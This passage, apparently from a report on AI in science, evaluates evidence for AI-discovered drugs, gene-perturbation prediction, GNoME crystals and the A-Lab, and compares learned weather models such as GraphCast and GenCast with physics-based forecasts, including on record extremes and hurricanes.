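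The samples are small, and the 95% intervals run from about 68% to 97% for the phase I rate and from 12% to 74% for the phase II rate. The phase II interval is compatible with AI making drugs better, worse or no different. Some of the failures were also business decisions, which are weak evidence about the drug itself. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* (2025), the developers of DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug, dropped it despite its good safety record in phase I.

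The drugs may also have been easier cases. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) reports Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and on chemistry unlikely to cause safety problems. Such drugs would do well in phase I however their developers found them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) adds that phase I mostly tests the molecule, while phase II tests whether the biological idea behind it is right. The results so far suggest that AI may help to design safe molecules, but there is no good evidence that it chooses better targets. Khairil and colleagues estimate that an AI-assisted candidate's chance of approval is still about 8–12%, the same as for other drugs.

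### Gene changes and a simple sum

Choosing a target well requires knowing how a cell responds when a drug or a mutation changes a gene's activity. Several groups had trained large networks on measurements from millions of single cells, partly in the hope of predicting these responses. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven deep learning models in *Nature Methods* in 2025.

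One test used data from an experiment that switched on 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together, and measured how the activity of other genes changed. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other pairs. The baseline only added the two genes' separate effects. If switching on gene A raises a third gene's activity by 0.5 on a logarithmic scale and gene B raises it by 0.3, the baseline predicts 0.8 for the pair. Every deep learning model had a larger average error than the baseline.

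The sum can't, by design, predict the most interesting cases, in which two genes together do something that neither does alone. The networks were no better at finding those cases than a baseline that always predicted no change. For single genes missing from the training data, no network consistently beat a simple linear model or a baseline that made the same prediction for every gene.

Later in 2025, Henry Miller and colleagues replied that the usual error measures fail to show what the networks have learned, because most genes hardly respond to any change. They reported that deep learning models beat uninformative baselines on measures that correct for this. That answers part of the criticism, but a method that beats a constant prediction may still be of little use for choosing a drug target.

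### 2.2 million crystals

In materials science, the first stages of discovery became easy even faster. In November 2023, Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented GNoME and its 2.2 million predicted crystals in *Nature*.

A crystal is stable, in the sense they used, if no mixture of other compounds with the same atoms has lower energy. Suppose one known compound has three A atoms for every B atom and an energy of −0.4 electronvolts per atom, and another has three B atoms for every A atom and an energy of −0.6. A mixture of equal amounts of the two averages −0.5. A new crystal with equal numbers of A and B atoms is stable if its energy is −0.55, but at −0.45 it would tend to break down into the other two.

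GNoME generates candidate crystals, largely by swapping elements in known ones, and a neural network estimates their energies. A slower physics calculation checks the most promising candidates, and the results are added to the training data. Over six rounds, the share of checked candidates that passed rose from under 6% to over 80%. The search produced 2.2 million crystals that are more stable than mixtures of previously known compounds. About 381,000 of them remain stable when they are also compared with one another.

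This is a large advance in proposing and ranking candidates. However, the check is a calculation, and it doesn't show how to make a crystal or what it would be good for. Merchant and colleagues found that other scientists had independently made 736 of the structures, which is good evidence that the energies are sensible.

In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri looked through the list of stable crystals and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were trivial variants of known compounds, with one element swapped for a similar one. Thousands contained scarce radioactive elements, which makes them impractical for nearly any product. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling the compounds "materials" before anyone had shown a use for them. Google DeepMind stood by the paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted compounds that laboratories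 had already made. Those results support the accuracy of the predictions, but they don't show that the compounds are useful. Cheetham and Seshadri did expect the list to contain some truly new compounds.

### The robot laboratory

On the same day, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder in Berkeley reported in *Nature* that a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. Its targets came from a public database of calculated crystals, which the team had compared with Google DeepMind's data. Software trained on published recipes chose which powders to mix and how hot to heat them. Robots mixed and heated the powders and took an X-ray measurement of each product, which another program used to assess whether the target had formed. When a recipe failed, the software suggested a different one.

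The weak point was judging whether the laboratory had made the predicted compound. X-rays bounce off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and produce peaks at particular angles. If a predicted compound has two metals that alternate in a fixed pattern, its structure repeats over a longer distance than that of a random mixture of the same metals, which adds a few weak peaks. If those peaks are missing, the laboratory has probably made the random mixture, which chemists may have known about for decades.

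In *PRX Energy* in 2024, Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined each of the A-Lab's products. They concluded that about two-thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the program's fits to the X-ray data were too poor to identify the compound present.

Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but he maintained that the A-Lab had made the compounds and said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. The A-Lab showed that robots can choose recipes and carry them out around the clock, but the claim of 41 new compounds depended on the X-ray evidence, where the critics have the better case. The predictions also contributed to the problem, because the calculations assumed that every element keeps to its own positions in the crystal.

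### What "AI discovered" should mean

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its molecular biology laboratory had made its first discovery. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a library of DNA sequences. They found a previously undescribed pattern of repeats around a known enzyme, which Anthropic compared to the pattern that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists objected that earlier work existed and that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The article says that narrowing down millions of sequences is valuable, but calls for clearer criteria for what counts as a discovery.

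One difficulty is that people judge untested ideas poorly. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, researchers who didn't know the source of each idea rated a language model's ideas for studies of language technology as more novel than those of human experts. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent weeks or months carrying out one of the ideas. After reviewers saw the results, their ratings of the model's ideas fell much more than their ratings of the human ones. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that a flood of untested hypotheses could hold science back.

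AI systems that keep revising their hypotheses as laboratory results arrive may help. Marinka Zitnik and colleagues argue for this approach in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), with scientists choosing which experiments to run. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but Zitnik's team describes the evidence for the full cycle of hypothesis and experiment as still often anecdotal. They note that biological tests, unlike checking a proof, are slow, expensive and only partly informative.

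Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can discover anything. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reject the view that a discoverer must understand what it has found. Either way, showing that a compound exists or a drug works requires the same evidence as it would if a human had found it.

A useful claim would therefore specify what the software chose and the last stage that the result passed. Chemists had already made halicin, so the discovery was that it kills bacteria, and the network's part was to put it on a list of 99 molecules. Rentosertib's molecule and target both came from software, but nobody yet knows whether it is an effective drug. The US Food and Drug Administration does not record whether developers used AI to find a drug, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), so sources can differ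 on which approved drug was the first "AI-discovered" one.

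## Forecasting the weather

Researchers can check a weather forecast within days, without an experiment, so the evidence here is much better than for new drugs. In 2023 two deep learning systems, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, had lower average errors than the best conventional forecast on most measures. They did worse on record heat and very strong storms, when warnings matter most, and researchers still disagreed in late 2026 about how serious that weakness is.

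### Solving equations on a grid

A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. A computer uses the equations of physics to calculate how each box changes over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the end of the forecast period. For example, if boxes are 9 kilometres wide and the wind blows at 10 metres per second, the air moves half a box in seven and a half minutes. If a box is at 14°C and its upwind neighbour is at 12°C, the neighbour's air replaces half the air in the box, which cools to 13°C. Real models also calculate pressure, heat and moisture, and use approximate formulas for clouds and anything else smaller than a box.

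The usual baseline is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its grid boxes are about 9 kilometres wide, and a ten-day forecast takes about an hour on a supercomputer. Small errors in the starting state grow into large ones within days, so ECMWF also runs an ensemble, ENS, of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting states. If a storm hits a city in 10 of the 50, the estimated probability of that happening is 20%.

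### Learning from past weather

Pangu-Weather and GraphCast contain no equations of motion. Their developers trained them on 39 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics-based model to fill the gaps.

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago. Each state has 227 values at each of 1,038,240 points, or about 236 million numbers. The program feeds each prediction back in as input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Errors add up over those steps, so the team trained the network on longer and longer runs, up to 12 steps.

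Pangu-Weather reduces the number of steps in a forecast by combining networks that predict different lengths of time ahead. In *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained separate networks to predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. A 56-hour forecast takes five steps, using the 24-hour network twice, the 6-hour network once and the 1-hour network twice.

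Most of the computing goes into training. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 Google AI chips, and training each of Pangu-Weather's four networks took about 16 days on 192 GPUs. Once trained, GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. Bi and colleagues report that Pangu-Weather runs in 1.4 seconds on one GPU, more than 10,000 times faster than ECMWF's system.

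### The comparison with HRES

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on weather from 2018, the year after the training data ended. They tested 1,380 targets, made up of 69 combinations of variable and altitude at 20 lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of them. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere, far above the weather people experience. When the two highest altitudes were excluded, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining 1,180 targets.

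These percentages measure how often a model won, not by how much, and the targets are not independent, since temperatures at neighbouring altitudes rise and fall together. On a standard measure of the large-scale pressure pattern, GraphCast's error was about 7% to 14% lower than ECMWF's. Pangu-Weather's five-day error on the same measure was 296.7 m²/s², compared with 333.7 m²/s² for ECMWF's forecast. These errors are equivalent to about 30 and 34 metres in the height of a pressure level.

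Starting GraphCast from ERA5's reconstructions for midnight and noon could have given it an unfair advantage over HRES, because those reconstructions use observations made up to nine hours later, while HRES's starting states use only three hours of later observations. Lam and colleagues instead started GraphCast from ERA5's 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. states, which also use three hours. Pangu-Weather's average error in locating 88 tropical cyclones five days ahead was 196 kilometres, compared with 272 for HRES. Bi and colleagues call that comparison "somewhat unfair" because their system started from reconstructed weather and HRES from data available at the time.

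### Why squared error blurs a forecast

Both systems learned by reducing squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass over a northern or a southern town. The table gives invented figures for how far the air pressure would fall in each town.

| | Northern town | Midway | Southern town |
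|---|---|---|---|
| Storm takes the northern track | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Storm takes the southern track | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Average of the two | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The average of the two possible storms is a broad, weak storm centred between the towns, which will not happen. Its errors are 20, 0 and 20 whichever track the storm takes, so its mean squared error is 800/3 = 267. Forecasting the northern track gives no error half the time and errors of 40, 0 and 40 otherwise, for an average squared error of 533. Training to minimise mean squared error therefore favours the weak storm, although it would be a poor basis for a warning in either town.

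Blurring could also have given GraphCast an unfair advantage on the scorecard. Lam and colleagues tested this by smoothing each system's forecasts by the amount that most reduced its errors. GraphCast still did better on 88.0% of targets, so blurring explains little of its lead in average error. But blurring does make GraphCast's forecasts less useful to someone who needs to know how strong a storm could get.

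### Ensembles of learned forecasts

One remedy is to train a network to produce many possible outcomes instead of their average. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) presented GenCast, which is a diffusion model, like most image generators. It turns random noise into one possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, based on the two latest states. Different noise produces a different storm track, and the storm on each track is sharp and at full strength.

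The score for such an ensemble, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), is

CRPS = average |member − outcome| − ½ × average |member − member|

where the second average covers all pairs, including each member paired with itself. In the northern town, suppose half of the members predict a fall of 40 and half predict 0, and the storm comes. The first average is 20 and the second is also 20, so the score is 20 − 10 = 10. An ensemble whose members all predict 20 scores 20. Lower is better, so the CRPS favours the ensemble that includes both tracks.

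By this measure, GenCast beat ENS on 97.2% of 1,320 targets in tests on 2019 weather. The team also trained a similar network without diffusion and made an ensemble by adding noise to its starting states. GenCast beat that ensemble on 99% of targets, so the gain came largely from the diffusion method. GenCast takes about eight minutes to produce one 15-day forecast on one chip, and the forecasts in an ensemble can run at the same time.

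Probabilities help people decide whether to prepare. If preparing for a cyclone costs a hundredth of the damage it would prevent, preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a cyclone is above 1%. An earlier version of the paper, *GenCast* (2023), estimates that at this cost ratio its cyclone forecasts were worth 11% more than ENS's one day ahead and 106% more five days ahead.

### Weather outside the training data

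An average over a whole year contains few extremes, and climate change keeps producing weather that is missing from the training data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* explains that climate scientists call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but too rare to appear in the historical record.

In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues trained copies of FourCastNet, an earlier learned model, on data without any tropical cyclones of category 3 or above, then tested them on storms of category 5, the strongest. The copies forecast ordinary weather as well as the model trained on all the data, but could not forecast the strongest storms accurately. When the team removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin, the model forecast strong storms there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

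GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar events had happened in other regions. But the main tests of GraphCast and GenCast left out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data are unreliable.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) systematically tested forecasts of record heat, cold and wind. They counted a value in 2020 as a record if it went beyond anything in the 1979–2017 data for the same place and month. They found 162,751 heat records, though neighbouring grid points often belong to the same heatwave. HRES had smaller errors on records than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third learned model, FuXi, at almost all lead times. The learned models forecast too few records, and the amount by which they fell short of a record value grew almost in proportion to the margin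 by which it broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have trouble extrapolating and that probabilistic ones probably do too.

Two papers from October 2026 dispute this. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, point out that the learned models in that test forecast an average of the possible outcomes, while HRES forecasts a single possible outcome. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 37, 39 or 41°C and the record is 40°C. A model that correctly forecasts the average, 39°C, never predicts a record and is 2 degrees too low whenever one occurs. An ensemble would give the record a one-in-three chance.

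This explains why the learned models fell short, but not fully why HRES did better. A single run that picked one of the three temperatures at random would also average 39 on record days, but its mean squared error on those days would be higher, at (16 + 4 + 0)/3 = 6.7, compared with 4 for always forecasting the average. Some of HRES's lead may come from the choice of reference data, the dataset treated as the truth. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, rescored deterministic forecasts (single forecasts without probabilities) for 2020 and found that changing only this dataset can reverse the ranking.

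Comparing ensembles with ensembles is fairer. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's ensemble with WeatherNext 2, GenCast's successor, for temperatures over land during 2022. They also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical correction that many weather services apply.

| | ECMWF ensemble | ECMWF ensemble, corrected | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat records above every member's forecast | 39–45% | 9–16% | 9–17% |
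| Heat records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Improvement in CRPS for all temperatures, three days ahead | baseline | 14% | 25% |

WeatherNext 2 predicted about the right number of heat records, while the physics ensemble predicted too few before correction and too many after it. The correction also closed more than half of the gap in overall score between the physics ensemble and WeatherNext 2, so a comparison with the uncorrected ensemble overstates what a weather service would gain by switching.

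Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on the same year. They beat ECMWF's ensemble on record heat and cold at almost every lead time, even when the old record was broken by a wide margin. Their advantage on record wind was smaller for the most extreme records and at longer lead times. The two studies disagree on whether ECMWF's ensemble forecasts too many or too few heat records, probably in part because they use different reference data and Van Velthoven's finding concerns the most extreme records. Both studies cover only one year, but together they are good evidence that learned models can forecast unprecedented heat.

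### The position and strength of storms

Learned models now predict the paths of tropical cyclones better than ECMWF's ensemble does. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared forecasts for 41 storms from 2025. The model behind WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities for the storm's position in about 90% of them, and GenCast did so in 78%.

Both learned models tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the average error of ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10%. ERA5 also underestimates peak winds, partly because its grid points are about 28 kilometres apart, so even a network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would still underestimate them. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than conventional models overall but did worse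 on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) used better training data to address the wind problem. They trained their model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on ECMWF's global data and on records of nearly 5,000 observed storms, which give the actual peak winds. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's average position error five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 335 for GenCast and 370 for ECMWF's ensemble.

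WeatherNext Cyclones also forecast wind speed more accurately than HAFS, the US weather agency's specialised high-resolution hurricane model. Its average error at three days was about 7 kilometres per hour lower, but the improvement was statistically significant only up to three and a quarter days ahead. Sudden strengthening is still hard to forecast. WeatherNext Cyclones scored about 0.5, and earlier models just under 0.3, on a measure that divides correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. A score of 0.5 could mean ten correct warnings, five false alarms and five misses.

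### Dependence on physics-based models

All of these systems depend on a conventional weather model, which helped produce the ERA5 data they trained on and helps produce the starting state of each new forecast. Satellites, aircraft and weather stations cover the atmosphere unevenly, so ECMWF combines their measurements with a recent short-range forecast to estimate conditions everywhere. Lam and colleagues therefore say that GraphCast should not be regarded as a replacement for conventional methods.

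Researchers are trying to remove the second dependence. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that predicts future observations directly from past ones, and the centre began bringing it into real-time use in November. Better training data are also coming. The first part of ERA6, the successor to ERA5, should appear towards the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

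### Daily use

ECMWF began running its own learned model, AIFS, as part of its regular service in February 2025 and added a learned ensemble in July. Both run alongside the physics-based forecasts. In December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* announced experimental learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

In forecasts of general weather in 2023, WeatherNext Cyclones beat ECMWF's ensemble on 99.2% of targets. Its seven-day forecasts were about as accurate as the ensemble's at a lead time 30 hours shorter. The US National Hurricane Center received WeatherNext Cyclones' forecasts during the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, and forecasters there began using them in their official predictions.

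Hurricane forecasters usually start from an average of several models, which tends to be more accurate than any one of them. Alet and colleagues calculated that adding WeatherNext Cyclones to two of the centre's averages would reduce errors in storm position by an average of 28% and errors in wind speed by 6%. For wind speed several days ahead, the existing average of older models was still more accurate than WeatherNext Cyclones alone.
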